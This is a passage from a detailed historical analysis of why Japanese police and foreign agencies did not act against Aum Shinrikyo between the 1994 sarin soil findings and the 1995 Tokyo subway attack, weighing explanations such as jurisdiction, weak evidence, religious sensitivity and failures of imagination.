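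On 16 November the NPA's forensic laboratory reported that the soil contained residue from sarin. The Asahi Shimbun describes the residue as a product of sarin breaking down, while the Cabinet Office report describes it as a by-product of making sarin. A by-product would be more incriminating, since it would suggest that somebody had made sarin there and not merely released it. In either case the laboratory did not find sarin itself, which is unsurprising three months after the leak.

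The Cabinet Office report says the smell at Kamikuishiki turned the investigation towards Aum, but Kakimi dates the change to August. Kakimi is the better witness on this point because he was receiving the reports and the instructor was not a police officer. The police already suspected Aum from the summer's clues, but the smell helped them by showing where to look for physical evidence.

Police could have tested the soil near Aum's buildings much sooner. Anyone could walk near the buildings and pick some up, and no account mentions needing a warrant. Ninety days passed between the smell and the order to take samples, and the result came forty days later. If the Yamanashi police had reported the dead plants to the NPA in July, the agency could have considered them together with the news about the judge and the chemicals in early August. On the same timetable, the laboratory would have reported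 in the second half of September.

Poor communication between police forces is a simpler explanation for this delay than nervousness about religion. Such nervousness may have discouraged the Yamanashi police from following up the complaint, but nobody has shown that it did. The law on religious corporations and the standard of evidence for a warrant had little to do with the delay, because police could collect the soil without permission from Aum or a judge.

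### Suspicion and proof

By early August 1994, the police had strong circumstantial grounds to suspect Aum of the Matsumoto attack. By 16 November, they knew from soil samples that sarin had been present beside one of its buildings. This made it much harder to explain an Aum affiliate's purchases of sarin ingredients as ordinary business. Aum claimed that others were gassing it, but that did not explain the purchases.

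The police still could not prove who had released the sarin in Matsumoto. They had no confession and no vehicle, and the soil evidence did not show who had been outside the judges' residence in June. According to the Senate staff, conclusive proof came with the arrests after the subway attack, when several members confessed.

That was a good reason not to charge anyone with the seven murders in November, but a much weaker reason to leave the compound alone, because a group that probably had a nerve agent was dangerous whether or not it had already used it. The Criminal Affairs Bureau evidently agreed, because it drew up a search plan nine days after the laboratory's report, but the police did not enter the compound until March.

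The public knew none of this. Anonymous letters accusing Aum had begun circulating among journalists that autumn, but Kono was still the only suspect most people had heard of. In mid-November, around the time the laboratory reported its result, he heard from the press that the police were again planning to arrest him.

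## Why did police not search after finding sarin residue?

On 16 November 1994 the National Police Agency (NPA) laboratory reported that soil from beside an Aum building contained sarin residue. Police had still not entered the compound when the subway attack took place 124 days later.

Most of the public evidence about the agency's decisions in those four months comes from Takashi Kakimi, the head of its Criminal Affairs Bureau. He retired in August 1996 and said almost nothing about the case for nearly thirty years. In 2024 a friend, a legal scholar, proposed a series of interviews, and Kakimi agreed because he thought he had a duty to record the police's decisions. His book came out in 2025.

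Kakimi is a strong witness on dates but a less reliable one on motives, because several people made these decisions and other senior officers have stressed different factors.

### The plan of 25 November

The Criminal Affairs Bureau drew up a basic search plan nine days after the laboratory's report. According to The Asahi Shimbun, police would first search Aum premises within two to three months over the confinement of a former nurse in Yamanashi, and later open a wider search over the abduction of the inn owner from Miyazaki. The bureau expected to use 600 investigators.

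Neither stage relied on the sarin. Detectives would have entered with a warrant for confinement and looked for signs of a chemical weapon once inside. This resembles the pretext warrants that Okudaira criticised, although confining someone is not a minor offence.

The plan was not very urgent, and even its supporters did not expect to search before late January. It also used few officers for the task; the police eventually sent more than four times as many. The first search would have warned Aum about the second, giving it time to move equipment, as it had before the Namino searches. Still, the plan would have put detectives inside Aum's buildings by late February at the latest.

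### The meeting of 15 December

Senior officers met on 15 December to decide whether to search. Kakimi attended with NPA head Takaji Kunimatsu, the director-general of the Security Bureau and the chief of the First Investigation Division. They talked for an hour and concluded that a search would be premature because they did not yet fully understand the details.

It is unclear which details they meant. They may have wanted stronger evidence about the nurse and the inn owner, or more information about what was in the buildings. Criminal detectives could investigate the confinement cases by interviewing victims and relatives. Finding out about a secret chemical plant was a job for intelligence officers, and the head of the bureau responsible for the security police was present.

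In *The lessons learned from the Tokyo subway sarin gas terrorist attack*, Kobayashi (2025) blames senior officers for this gap, arguing that the police could collect and analyse intelligence well enough, but their leaders never told the intelligence department clearly what they needed to know. That fits the outcome of the meeting, since the officers postponed a search for lack of information and no account mentions an order to the security police to obtain it. Some intelligence work eventually took place. In mid-March the weekly magazine *Shukan Shincho* quoted an unnamed security official as saying that the NPA's Security Bureau and the Tokyo police were gathering evidence against Aum.

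The next decision with a known date came on 24 February, 71 days after the meeting. Kakimi told The Japan Times that the police "didn't expect an attack", which helps to explain why they thought they could wait. If Aum was not about to attack, a failed search could have done far more harm than a delay.

Yet the police already suspected Aum of the Matsumoto attack, which had killed seven people. In an issue of the magazine *Marco Polo* on sale by 17 January, the American terrorism specialist Kyle Olson also warned that Tokyo's subway was vulnerable to poison gas and that the culprits would choose a bigger target next time. No one has shown that Olson had special access to the police investigation.

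### Did the police have enough evidence?

Kakimi says the police delayed mainly because they lacked the evidence to arrest suspects in the two confinement cases. This may be true, but they did not have to make arrests before searching. Kakimi acknowledged to The Asahi Shimbun that they could have searched before they finished investigating, because they suspected there was sarin on the premises.

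The NPA presumably wanted to make arrests and search at the same time. If officers had searched and found nothing, Aum would have called it persecution, destroyed whatever they had missed and gone to court. Arresting senior members on the same day would have reduced that risk. This was reasonable planning for an ordinary criminal case, but it made the search for a nerve agent depend on progress in two kidnapping inquiries.

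Police had other cases that could have justified a search. The former army chemical instructor who had thought Yoshiyuki Kono innocent counts six in a paper on the website of Japan's Cabinet Office, but he adds that the legal basis for searching every Aum facility was weak. He was not a police officer and does not list the six, so the number needs some caution.

His second point matters because a warrant covers particular places. Police could not have used the nurse's confinement to search Aum premises all over Japan without showing some connection, but they did not need to search every building. The inn owner had been a prisoner at Kamikuishiki, where the suspected plant was, and by December he had been released and could describe where members had held him.

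### Was making sarin a crime?

Making sarin was not in itself a crime in Japan in 1994. Fujita, drawing on an interview with Tokyo prosecutor Kamigaki, explains that the country had no general law against organised crime or against making or possessing such a poison. If officers had found a bottle of sarin at Kamikuishiki, they could not have arrested its owner just for having it. The Penal Code did punish preparation for murder, and prosecutors later used that offence in the case of Aum's sarin plant, but it required proof of intent to kill.

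The soil result was less useful than it looks because possessing sarin was not an offence. If it had been, the laboratory's report alone would have been a strong basis for a warrant, and the police would not have needed the nurse or the inn owner.

However, somebody had used sarin to murder seven people in Matsumoto less than five months earlier. Detectives could have asked a judge for a warrant in that case, citing the soil, Aum's chemical purchases and the lawsuit over its land. Nagano police had obtained a murder warrant for Kono's house within a day, on much weaker grounds. Neither Kakimi's interview nor the review of his book explains why the November plan did not use the Matsumoto murders.

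The Nagano police may have held off partly because they still suspected Kono. To apply to search Aum for the same murders, they would have had to admit, at least to a judge, that they had probably been pursuing the wrong man.

The legal gap mattered again after the subway attack, when the prosecutor-general, Yusuke Yoshinaga, told his staff to use every law available. Kamigaki recalled that the investigation became a series of steps "close to illegal", which he compared to wartime measures. He was confident the public would support them. The police could not count on such support in November 1994, when the public still suspected Kono.

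### Danger to the officers

According to the review *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, the police also decided that raiding the sarin plant would endanger officers' lives. They would have needed protective clothing and other help from the Defense Agency (now the Ministry of Defense), and they had to consult prosecutors.

The danger of a search was a serious concern. Few detectives had any training in chemical weapons, and Aum's leaders had already shown that they would use sarin against people they considered enemies. An accident could also have harmed the members living at Kamikuishiki, including children, and the farmers next door.

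But the protective equipment existed, and the police obtained it quickly once they had decided to act. According to the Cabinet Office paper, its writer came home late on 17 March 1995 to a message telling him to report to the army's chemical school the next day. The staff there were hurriedly preparing to teach protection against nerve agents, and packed 400 masks and suits. On the morning of 19 March, 400 riot police arrived at an army base at Asaka, near Tokyo. They spent about half a day learning to recognise a nerve agent, put on the equipment and decontaminate themselves. Afterwards the instructors whispered to each other that a police search for sarin must be coming.

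The message reached him on the evening of the day senior officers effectively chose a date for the search, so that decision probably prompted the request. The army needed less than two days to equip and train 400 people. It might have been able to do the same in December, but no account mentions an earlier request. The shortage of protective equipment seems to have been more a result of the delay than a cause.

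The Metropolitan Police Department (MPD) had only just received the suits it had ordered after the Matsumoto attack. In recollections published by Japan's Ministry of Justice, an officer says he was getting ready to show them to the head of the MPD on the morning of 20 March when the emergency calls from the subway began.

The danger was also a reason to act sooner. If the buildings were too dangerous for police to enter without protection, it was risky to leave their contents in Aum's hands.

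### The missing Tokyo case

Kakimi's third reason was that Aum had supposedly committed no crime in Tokyo. According to the review of his book, only the Nagano, Yamanashi and Kanagawa forces had jurisdiction to investigate the group at the end of 1994. Kazuo Kaneko, who led the MPD's main homicide division until shortly before the search, also recalled having no information about Aum in Tokyo.

The belief was wrong. Within six weeks of the search plan, members used VX against two of Aum's opponents in Tokyo. Aum members also broke into the MPD itself in November 1994 to steal data on driving licences, according to the staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

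It is not clear when the police learned who was behind the break-in. The second VX attack gave them a better chance to open a case in Tokyo. The victim, Hiroyuki Nagaoka of the victims' association, collapsed three days after a national newspaper reported sarin residue near an Aum building. If detectives had treated his illness as a possible poisoning, the MPD might have had a Tokyo case eight weeks earlier than it did.

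The dates Kakimi gives also weaken the argument about jurisdiction. On 24 February the Criminal Affairs Bureau decided to carry out its plan in early March with about 3,000 investigators, five times the original number. Aum members abducted Kiyoshi Kariya in Tokyo four days later, and the MPD joined the investigation after that. The NPA therefore thought, at least in late February, that it could assemble such a large force without a Tokyo case. It may have been counting on officers from many prefectures, or hoping that the MPD would lend some.

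The lack of a Tokyo case probably made the operation slower and harder to organise, because the MPD had the riot police, detectives and specialists, and its leaders had little reason to commit them to another force's investigation. But the Yamanashi police could still have legally searched Kamikuishiki with a warrant of their own.

### Nervousness about religion

Kakimi did not mention Aum's religious status among his reasons in the Asahi Shimbun interview, but other senior officials have often mentioned it. Fujita quotes Yukihiko Inoue, who led the MPD during the 1995 investigation, as saying that investigating religious groups was "taboo" at the time. Katsuhiko Ikeda, the former head of security in Osaka, said that the police hesitated because Aum was a religious group and so lacked intelligence about it. The former prosecutor Tatsuo Kainaka said that investigators and the media noticed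 suspicious things about Aum but held back for fear of being accused of religious persecution.

Kunimatsu's view matters most because he headed the agency and attended the 15 December meeting. He said in 2018 that the police "may have been" too cautious because Aum was a religious group, but he did not say that anyone raised religion at the meeting. The army instructor went further, writing that Aum's religious status undeniably made investigators less resolute, but he was outside the police.

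These statements conflict with Kakimi's less than they seem to, because nervousness about religion would have led officers to ask for more evidence, as those at the meeting did. The decision alone therefore cannot show how much religion mattered.

### The Yomiuri report of 1 January

The NPA lost control of the timing on New Year's Day 1995, when the Yomiuri Shimbun, one of Japan's largest newspapers, reported the sarin residue on its front page. The story carried the byline of its police reporter, Akihiko Misawa, so the information very probably came from inside the police.

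According to the Cabinet Office paper, the article shocked both the police and Aum. Some officers wanted to search immediately, but those who wanted more corroboration prevailed. Aum reacted much faster. Asahara told Tomomasa Nakagawa, the doctor who had taken part in the Sakamoto murders, to get rid of everything connected with sarin. Aum stopped all work on its plant and began to disguise the building as a place of worship, with a large figure of the god Shiva in front of the machinery.

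Nakagawa later said that he had expected the press to find out about the sarin one day, but not so soon. Aum had about 20 litres of sarin in storage, along with the nerve agents VX and soman and illegal drugs. Aum kept destroying and hiding things until about the end of February, and Nakagawa recalled not sleeping for the first three days.

The article therefore warned Aum eleven weeks before the subway attack, and no later leak could have caused the police to lose as much evidence. It also removed one of the better reasons for waiting, which was the hope that Aum did not know about the soil test and would leave its equipment in place. After 1 January every week of delay gave Aum more time to clean up, and officers should have been able to guess this. A search in the first days of the year might well have found the sarin itself.

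On the other hand, the report probably saved lives, though nobody in the police seems to have planned this. Members made the sarin for the subway from ingredients that Nakagawa's team had failed to destroy, and that batch was impure. Chemical weapons experts told the Senate staff that tens of thousands could have died if Aum had not made mistakes with the sarin and its release. If Aum had kept its 20 litres, it would have had far more to use in March.

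*Shukan Shincho* wrote about the Matsumoto judges in February, and the March issue of *Takarajima 30* raised the suspicion that Aum was producing sarin in Satyam No. 7, the building next to where detectives had taken the soil. By then, readers of these magazines knew the outline of what the NPA had known since November.

### The Kobe earthquake

On 17 January an earthquake in Kobe killed more than 6,000 people. A lawyer for Aum's victims has cited it, along with elections, as a reason for the delay. It probably contributed, since rescue work drew in large numbers of police and soldiers, and a search of Kamikuishiki needed both.

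But the earthquake came a month after the decision that a search was premature, so it cannot explain that decision. It also did not stop the NPA from approving a much larger operation five weeks later. It might account for some of the time between 15 December and 24 February, but the Asahi Shimbun does not mention it among Kakimi's reasons.

The elections are an even weaker explanation, because the NPA settled on a search in March, before they were held. A security official cited in *Shukan Shincho* had expected the search after the elections, probably by early May, which suggests that some officers wanted to keep the two apart.

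### The abduction of Kiyoshi Kariya

On 28 February, four days after the NPA decided to search in early March, Aum members abducted Kariya, the notary's office manager, in Tokyo. The Kanagawa police list the offence as unlawful arrest and confinement resulting in death, but at first investigators were looking for a man who might still be alive.

Kariya's case resembled that of the inn owner, but nobody had yet searched the place where Aum had held the inn owner. After Kariya's kidnapping, the police planned a national search within three weeks. They had better evidence this time, in the fingerprints from the kidnappers' van, and the press was paying attention. But the largest difference was probably that the crime fell under the jurisdiction of the MPD, which now had both a reason to investigate Aum and the means to do it.

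Kariya's abduction also changed the timetable. The NPA had planned to search in early March, but now it had to agree on a date and method with the MPD. Kakimi says that the MPD wanted an early search of Aum's facilities in Tokyo, while the NPA wanted to search Tokyo, Kamikuishiki and the other sites simultaneously.

Both positions made sense. The MPD was trying to find Kariya, who had been kidnapped, and every day mattered if he was still alive. He was already dead, but the police did not know that. The NPA had reason to worry that a search in Tokyo would give the people at Kamikuishiki several hours or days of warning. Combining the two operations was more ambitious and took longer.

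On 17 March the two sides effectively agreed to search on 22 March. Senior investigators met again on 19 March but did not confirm the date because they still disagreed over the arrangements. Kakimi intended to settle the date the next day, after reporting to Kunimatsu. The search that Aum meant to disrupt was therefore still provisional when the five attackers boarded their trains.

The abduction made a large search possible, but it also appears to have helped delay that search by two weeks or more. The NPA had hesitated so often that it might not have kept to early March even without the abduction. However, the bureau had at least made a decision, and the abduction led it to reconsider the arrangements.

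### Did someone tip off Aum?

According to the review of his book, Kakimi writes that six Aum followers were serving in the MPD. He therefore cannot rule out that one of them warned the group, as an Aum member in the Kumamoto police had done before the Namino searches.

The timing looks suspicious. On 17 March senior officers effectively chose the 22nd for the search, and Asahara ordered the attack on the 18th. By then the secret had spread beyond a few people. The army's chemical school heard on the night of the 17th about the training, and by the 19th its instructors and 400 riot police could guess what it was for. Any of the six followers might have noticed the preparations without seeing the plan.

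However, Aum could have expected a search without an informer. Japan's Ministry of Justice attributes Asahara's fear to press reports, from January onwards, about Aum's possible crimes and the progress of the investigation. On 16 March *Shukan Shincho* went on sale with its article on the coming raid. The article concluded that a showdown "appears imminent" but put the raid as late as May, so Aum's leaders either had better information or decided not to risk waiting.

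The Senate staff wrote that the police had evidence that Aum's leaders planned the attack after they "discovered" that the police were going to raid them in search of Kariya. The leaders could have learned of the raid from a leak or made a sensible guess. The staff did not publish a source for the discovery.

Another detail in the Senate staff's chronology is evidence against the idea that a leak after 17 March prompted the attack. Earlier in March, members placed three pieces of luggage containing sprayers in Kasumigaseki station, which was also the target on the 20th. The chronology doesn't give the day, but if it was before the 17th, Aum was preparing to attack the station before anyone could have told it the date of the search.

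Evidence that Aum had no warning is also thin. According to Yomiuri Shimbun's *Day of Judgment / Cultists loyal despite Matsumoto's arrest* (2004), a follower who left a Tokyo facility during the search on 22 March told police that none of the leaders had warned him. But leaders who hid the weapons programme from most members were unlikely to have told an ordinary follower what they knew, and he had no reason to incriminate them.

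No leak has been proven, but the police's conduct makes that hard to find reassuring. On 30 March 1995 a gunman seriously wounded Kunimatsu outside his home. McCarthy (1996) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that a junior officer who belonged to Aum had confessed to the shooting, and that a senior officer had not reported the confession. Nobody was tried for the shooting before the time limit for prosecution passed, so the confession may well have been false. The episode does not establish who knew of the search plan, but it shows that a senior officer was prepared to hide an embarrassing connection between the police and Aum.

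Kakimi's account establishes that there were six followers, and one of them may have warned Aum. But no published evidence identifies an officer who passed on the date, and the other information Aum had is enough to explain what it did.

### The search of 22 March

The search went ahead on the provisional date despite the attack. The MPD entered Kamikuishiki on suspicion of Kariya's unlawful arrest and confinement, the type of offence that the NPA had chosen as its grounds in November. Officers freed captives there. According to the Senate staff, police conducting the raids found six former members whom Aum had confined.

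Two months of disposal work had not emptied the site. The Los Angeles Times article *Japanese Police Seek Sect Leader as Probe Widens* (1995) reports that by 24 March police had found large stores of the basic materials for sarin and wanted to question Asahara. An anonymous caller threatened to blow up the town hall and gas the villagers if the searches continued.

Some time later, the officer from the MPD's equipment section went to search another building with army chemical specialists. The follower whom the police had asked to witness the search refused to go in, saying there were many dangerous things inside. The building held almost 600 drums of chemicals, including ingredients for sarin.

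## Why did intelligence agencies in Japan and abroad overlook Aum?

Most of what the police knew about Aum before March 1995 came from criminal investigations. The security police and the Public Security Intelligence Agency (PSIA) were responsible for spotting violent groups early, but there is little sign that either warned anyone about Aum.

### Agencies built to watch the left

Hughes argues that Japan's security agencies had learned to recognise one kind of enemy, the radical left, which Aum did not resemble. Left-wing groups were easy to identify because they announced their aims. The Red Army Faction, which student radicals formed in 1969, held public meetings to call for revolution, and its members agreed when the authorities called them revolutionaries. This was legal as long as they only talked.

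The police did well against such groups inside Japan, so the security police had little reason to doubt their methods. In November 1969 they arrested many of the faction's members at a mountain training camp, where they were preparing to attack the prime minister's residence. In February 1972 they defeated an offshoot, the United Red Army, after a ten-day siege. They failed to prevent some attacks, such as the 1974 bombing of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which killed eight people. But the Japanese Red Army, the group behind the deadliest attacks overseas, operated from Lebanon, partly because policing at home was so effective.

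The PSIA's organisation reflected the same priorities. Until 1996, four of the seven sections in its two investigative bureaux dealt with the Communist Party, radical groups, labour disputes and two violent left-wing factions. The other three covered the main association of pro-North Korean residents, foreign affairs and the far right. In a confidential 1971 publication, the agency traced more than 100 left-wing groups to the Communist Party, although the party had publicly given up violent revolution in 1955. Before April 1995, the PSIA had no section for religious groups and no expertise in them, and its official policy was that they were not its responsibility.

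Yet the agency badly needed a new target. Its staff had shrunk by about an eighth since 1973, and the collapse of the Soviet Union had removed much of its purpose. The agency was planning to spend less effort on the Communist Party even before Aum became a major concern. After the subway attack, it moved within weeks to have Aum banned. Its officials would have gained a great deal by exposing Aum a year earlier, so their silence suggests that they did not know the group was violent.

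The police admitted a similar gap in their 1996 White Paper. They wrote that they had concentrated on organised crime and on groups known for violence, and that their arrangements for gathering information on religious groups were "insufficient". This is weaker evidence than the PSIA's organisation chart, because it was less damaging for the police to admit that they had not been watching than to admit that they had been watching and had not acted.

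### Aum's declaration of war

Hughes calls Aum a "non-specific" threat, meaning that the authorities could not easily tell who the enemy was or what it wanted. This description fits the Matsumoto attack, for which nobody claimed responsibility, better than it fits Aum's publications.

On 6 January 1995, the press officer at the Israeli embassy in Tokyo showed Schreiber, who was monitoring antisemitic books and magazines, the latest issue of the Aum periodical *Vajrayana Sacca*. About 95 of its pages attacked Jews, and it formally declared war on a "world shadow government" that was supposedly murdering and brainwashing people. It also listed "black aristocrats" said to have sold their souls to the devil, including Emperor Akihito, Crown Princess Masako, two former prime ministers and the leaders of two other religious movements.

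The television presenter Dave Spector, who was also on the list, recalls that it had fourteen names. When he arrived at the public broadcaster NHK to record a programme, he found that staff had left his name off his dressing-room door as a precaution against assassination.

If a left-wing faction had declared war and named the emperor as an enemy, the security police would almost certainly have investigated it. Aum's magazine was not secret, and Schreiber collected some of the group's other literature for free from its Tokyo publishing office. So the agencies could have learned from Aum's own publications that it saw itself as at war.

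However, the magazine would have been easy to dismiss. Large Japanese bookshops had whole sections on Jewish conspiracies, and in 1993 a leading business newspaper had carried a large advertisement for four such books. Much of the declaration repeated their claims, so an intelligence officer who read it in isolation might reasonably have thought it was just following a fashion. But by January 1995, the National Police Agency (NPA) had known for seven weeks that there was sarin residue beside one of Aum's buildings, so the threats deserved a much closer reading.

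### The anonymous letters

Some Japanese commentators think the security police knew much more about Aum than they admitted. Their main evidence is a series of anonymous letters that journalists began to receive after the Matsumoto attack, when the public still suspected Yoshiyuki Kono. The writers, who have never been identified, blamed Aum for that attack and other crimes, and knew a good deal about how the group worked.

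A disillusioned follower may have written the letters. According to Schreiber, people who studied them thought the writer or writers understood chemistry and had inside knowledge of Aum. Aum killed defectors, so a former member had a reason not to sign.

The other explanation is that the security police had an agent inside Aum and were leaking what he learned to discredit the group. Hughes found this theory in Japanese weekly magazines from 1995 and 1996. Its supporters argue that Asahara's 1990 election campaign had already made the security police see Aum as a possible threat to political stability. Aum's contacts in Russia would have added to their interest. The police would have written anonymously because an open accusation might have exposed illegal surveillance, and people would have asked why they had not prevented the Matsumoto attack.

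The theory's claim of illegal surveillance is believable, since security officers in Kanagawa tapped a Communist Party official's telephone for months in the 1980s. But the theory also depends on the police having an agent who knew about the sarin, which Aum's leaders hid from most members. No officer has described such an agent and no document mentions one. If the police had one, it is odd that the NPA relied on a detective disguised as a hiker to find out whether there had been sarin at Kamikuishiki.

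That objection is not decisive, because the security police might have kept their source secret from the criminal police. Takashi Kakimi, who ran the NPA's Criminal Affairs Bureau, told The Japan Times (2025) that "we were completely behind", but he could speak with authority only about the criminal police.

An ordinary detective might also have written some of the letters. By mid-November 1994, officers in several forces knew enough to accuse Aum, and one of them probably gave the soil result to the Yomiuri Shimbun. The many letters may have had more than one author, but a former member still seems the most likely source of the letters containing detailed inside information.

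The letters show that the accusation was circulating in Tokyo's newsrooms from the autumn of 1994, and the security police could have learned of it there without an agent. Because the writers sent the letters after the Matsumoto attack, they are not evidence that the security police knew about Aum's weapons before it.

### What senior officers asked for

Kobayashi, a terrorism and intelligence specialist at Meiji University, blames senior officers for not giving their intelligence staff "requirements", or instructions about what information the officers needed. Without these, Kobayashi argues, the staff did not produce the information needed to prevent an attack.

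The soil test supports him to some extent, because the NPA got the result within weeks of asking. But taking soil from beside a stream is far easier than finding out what was happening inside a closed commune. If nervousness about religion had also left the police short of intelligence, as Katsuhiko Ikeda thought, an order from the top would have helped, but officers would still have had to build sources from nothing.

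Hughes and Kobayashi may be describing different parts of the same failure, since senior officers who had spent their careers monitoring the radical left were unlikely to think of asking about a yoga group. The difference matters mostly for the remedy. Hughes's account implies that the agencies had to change their idea of what a threat looked like, while Kobayashi's implies that leaders had to give their intelligence staff proper instructions, and Japan has since reorganised its agencies to make sure that they do.

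The absence of any attack on the same scale since then is only weak evidence for Kobayashi's conclusion, though he suggests it may support it. Japan had not had an attack like the subway attack before 1995 either, and the police arrested almost all of Aum's leaders within six months of it.

### Aum in Australia and Russia

Aum's members had more freedom abroad than earlier Japanese terrorists because they travelled as representatives of a religious group. Kiyohide Hayakawa, one of the Sakamoto family's killers, did much of the travelling.

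In April 1993 Hayakawa and two other members flew to Perth, in Western Australia, to look for remote farmland. The staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the trip from Australian police documents. The visitors told their estate agent that they wanted to do experiments "of benefit to humankind". At several farms they went off on their own for hours with a laptop and stuck electrodes into the ground. Aum then paid about $400,000, through a front company, for Banjawarn, a 500,000-acre sheep farm with a known uranium deposit. Hayakawa asked a geologist what a ship would cost and mentioned exporting uranium ore in drums.

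Asahara arrived in September with 24 followers, including five girls under fifteen without their parents. That month two members pleaded guilty in Perth to carrying dangerous chemicals on an aircraft. After the subway attack it emerged that Aum had tested sarin on sheep at the farm in 1993.

The Australian authorities treated the chemicals as an air safety offence, which on its face it was. To suspect anything more, an investigator would have had to talk to the estate agent and the geologist, or ask the Japanese police about the visitors. The Japanese police could have told the Australians about Hayakawa's arrest in the Namino case and Aum's suspected link with a missing family. The obstacle to sharing this information looks much like the one between Japanese prefectures, with the added difficulty of a national border.

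Aum had influential contacts in Russia. The Justice Ministry registered it as a religious organisation in June 1992, three months after Asahara flew to Moscow on a chartered aircraft with 300 followers. A Japanese official document confirms that on this trip he met the vice-president, the speaker of parliament and Oleg Lobov, who later became secretary of Russia's Security Council. Press reports alleged that Aum had paid Lobov between $500,000 and $100 million, but the figures vary so widely that they were probably guesses.

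Lobov denied helping Aum and said it had duped him. He also said that neither the foreign ministry nor the Russian intelligence service had warned him about it. He had good reason to blame others, but if he was telling the truth, the intelligence service either knew nothing against Aum or did not share what it knew with one of the country's most senior security officials.

Russian parents, like Japanese parents, had been complaining about Aum. A group of them sued it at the end of 1992, and in July 1994 the Justice Ministry cancelled Aum's registration on a technicality. A few weeks later the Moscow authorities registered it again under another name. Belarus, by contrast, refused to let Aum open a branch and kept it off the radio.

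Aum also showed signs of interest in weapons. In 1994 it imported a Soviet-made Mi-17 military transport helicopter through Azerbaijan. Japanese customs cleared the helicopter, and Aum then asked about certification for a larger model. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, his 1999 journal article, the terrorism specialist Kyle Olson writes that in early 1994 Russian radio quoted Aum doctors discussing Ebola as a possible weapon. The article misdates other events, including Aum's election campaign, so this claim needs some caution.

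These Russian connections weaken Hughes's argument. Hayakawa visited Russia 21 times between 1992 and 1995 and spent 180 days there. Aum broadcast to Japan every evening from a radio tower in Vladivostok. The PSIA had a foreign affairs section and had spent forty years looking for Moscow's influence in Japan, so it might have been expected to notice a Japanese group with airtime and political contacts in Russia. Aum's status as a religion, which put it outside the PSIA's responsibilities, explains the lapse better than the agency's preoccupation with communism.

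### The American agencies

The Senate staff concluded that no American law-enforcement or intelligence agency had regarded Aum as dangerous before 20 March 1995. One counterterrorism officer told them that Aum members "simply were not on anybody's radar screen". Hughes also applies the phrase to Japanese agencies, but the staff were writing only about American ones.

Aum opened a New York office in 1987, eight years before the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Cult a Threat to U.S., Panel Told*, the office tried to obtain advanced equipment, computers and software, but investigators found no evidence that it had sent military equipment to Japan. In late 1993, Aum members took helicopter lessons in Florida.

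Some American companies became suspicious about why Aum wanted their products, and the sales fell through, but agencies did not learn of these cases unless the companies reported them. Other companies asked too few questions or did not care. The Senate staff also suggested that American intelligence was looking mainly for chemical and biological weapons held by foreign governments. Police and intelligence agencies did not always know what information the others needed.

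American agencies had a better excuse than Japanese ones for overlooking Aum. The group had not attacked anyone in the United States, and its purchases there looked commercial. American agencies also depended on Japan for most of what they could learn about Aum, and the Japanese police seem to have shared little. The journalist David Kaplan, who wrote a book about Aum with Andrew Marshall, says the Japanese authorities failed to share intelligence even after the raids, which infuriated the American and Australian police.

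After the Yomiuri Shimbun's report of 1 January 1995, however, American officials in Tokyo did not need secret sources. They could have read that report and the magazine articles that followed. If the Senate staff are right, eleven weeks of such coverage did not persuade any American agency that Aum was dangerous. By October, officials were taking much weaker reports seriously. The CIA's three-page memorandum *Possible Threats by Aum Shinrikyo to US Interests* (1995) begins with speculation in the Japanese press that Aum had planned to assassinate President Clinton.

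### Kyle Olson's forecast

Olson worked outside government and had studied the Matsumoto attack. The Senate staff called his analysis of it the most accurate anyone produced. According to their summary, he thought unnamed terrorists had carried it out as a dry run and that the next attack would be in the Tokyo subway.

Olson seems to have named the subway as a likely target, but with less certainty than the Senate staff's summary implies. In Schreiber's account of the *Marco Polo* article, Olson called the subway vulnerable but predicted only that the criminals would next choose "a larger stage". When Marshall interviewed him, Olson described the Matsumoto attack as a "preliminary" to an attack on a bigger city, perhaps Tokyo, but also thought the culprits might use the threat of sarin for political extortion.

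He was right on the most important point, that Matsumoto had been a test. But he did not identify Aum, so the police could not have learned from his article whom to search. It also went on sale on the day of the Kobe earthquake, when senior officials probably had little time to read magazines.

The NPA already had a suspect when the article appeared, but unlike Olson, it did not expect another attack. Tokyo's security police were preparing for one and had ordered protective suits after Matsumoto, but the officer whose recollections Japan's Ministry of Justice published knew almost nothing about Aum while working on that order.

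## Which explanation fits best, and would an earlier search have prevented the attack?

Former officials, lawyers and outside writers have offered five main explanations for why the police did not stop Aum: its religious status protected it, the division between police forces hid the pattern of crimes, detectives lacked evidence, nobody could imagine a religious group committing mass murder, and the agencies were rivals. Most accounts combine several. Asking how the police would have behaved if each had been the main reason helps to separate them.

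### Five explanations

The Religious Corporations Act did not keep the police out, since they searched Aum's premises in 1990 and 1995, while it was a religious corporation. Officers may still have been afraid of seeming to persecute a religion. The quick search of Yoshiyuki Kono's house suggests that they treated Aum more gently than other suspects, and the Kanagawa police blamed Aum's religious status for part of the delay in the Sakamoto case. But this fear does not explain why nobody tested the soil near Aum's buildings for three months after the July 1994 fumes, since testing it did not require confronting Aum.

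Two cases fit the explanation that jurisdiction was the main obstacle. The Tokyo police dropped a lead in the Sakamoto case in 1991 because the crime had taken place in Yokohama, but moved fast when Aum abducted Kiyoshi Kariya in Tokyo. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2001 that much of the evidence against Aum had been available all along, including chemical purchases by dummy companies, aerial photographs of Aum's helicopter and records of contacts with Russian officials. The newspaper did not say which agency held what, but the list suggests that the evidence was in different files.

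However, the 1993 fumes led to no action against Aum even though they came from a building in Tokyo, within a single jurisdiction. By mid-November 1994 the National Police Agency (NPA) had brought together the most important facts, but police did not search Aum's facilities for another four months.

Weak evidence explains why nobody arrested Asahara much better than why nobody searched his buildings. No account mentions a judge refusing a warrant against Aum, and the police did not go in to free the inn owner from Miyazaki even though they had a good case. The lack of a law against making poison gas was a real difficulty in late 1994, but officers had other crimes to act on.

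If officials could not imagine what Aum was doing, we would expect them to have mistaken each clue for something ordinary and felt no urgency even when the evidence became alarming, and people outside the Japanese police to have made the same mistake. All of this happened. Officials in Tokyo kept the fluid from the 1993 incident without testing it for bacteria, and the NPA planned its search for late January at the earliest because it did not expect an attack. Australian police treated Aum's chemicals as a danger to aircraft, and American agencies did not notice the group. The Los Angeles Times similarly concluded that police are bad at acting on risks their training manuals do not describe.

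The weakness of this explanation is that investigating a kidnapping doesn't take much imagination. Even officers who thought Aum was merely an unpleasant sect should have rescued its captives. The journalist David Kaplan told Schreiber that the police had not followed up complaints of fraud, intimidation, kidnapping and even murder, and that health officials had never looked into Aum's clinics and laboratories.

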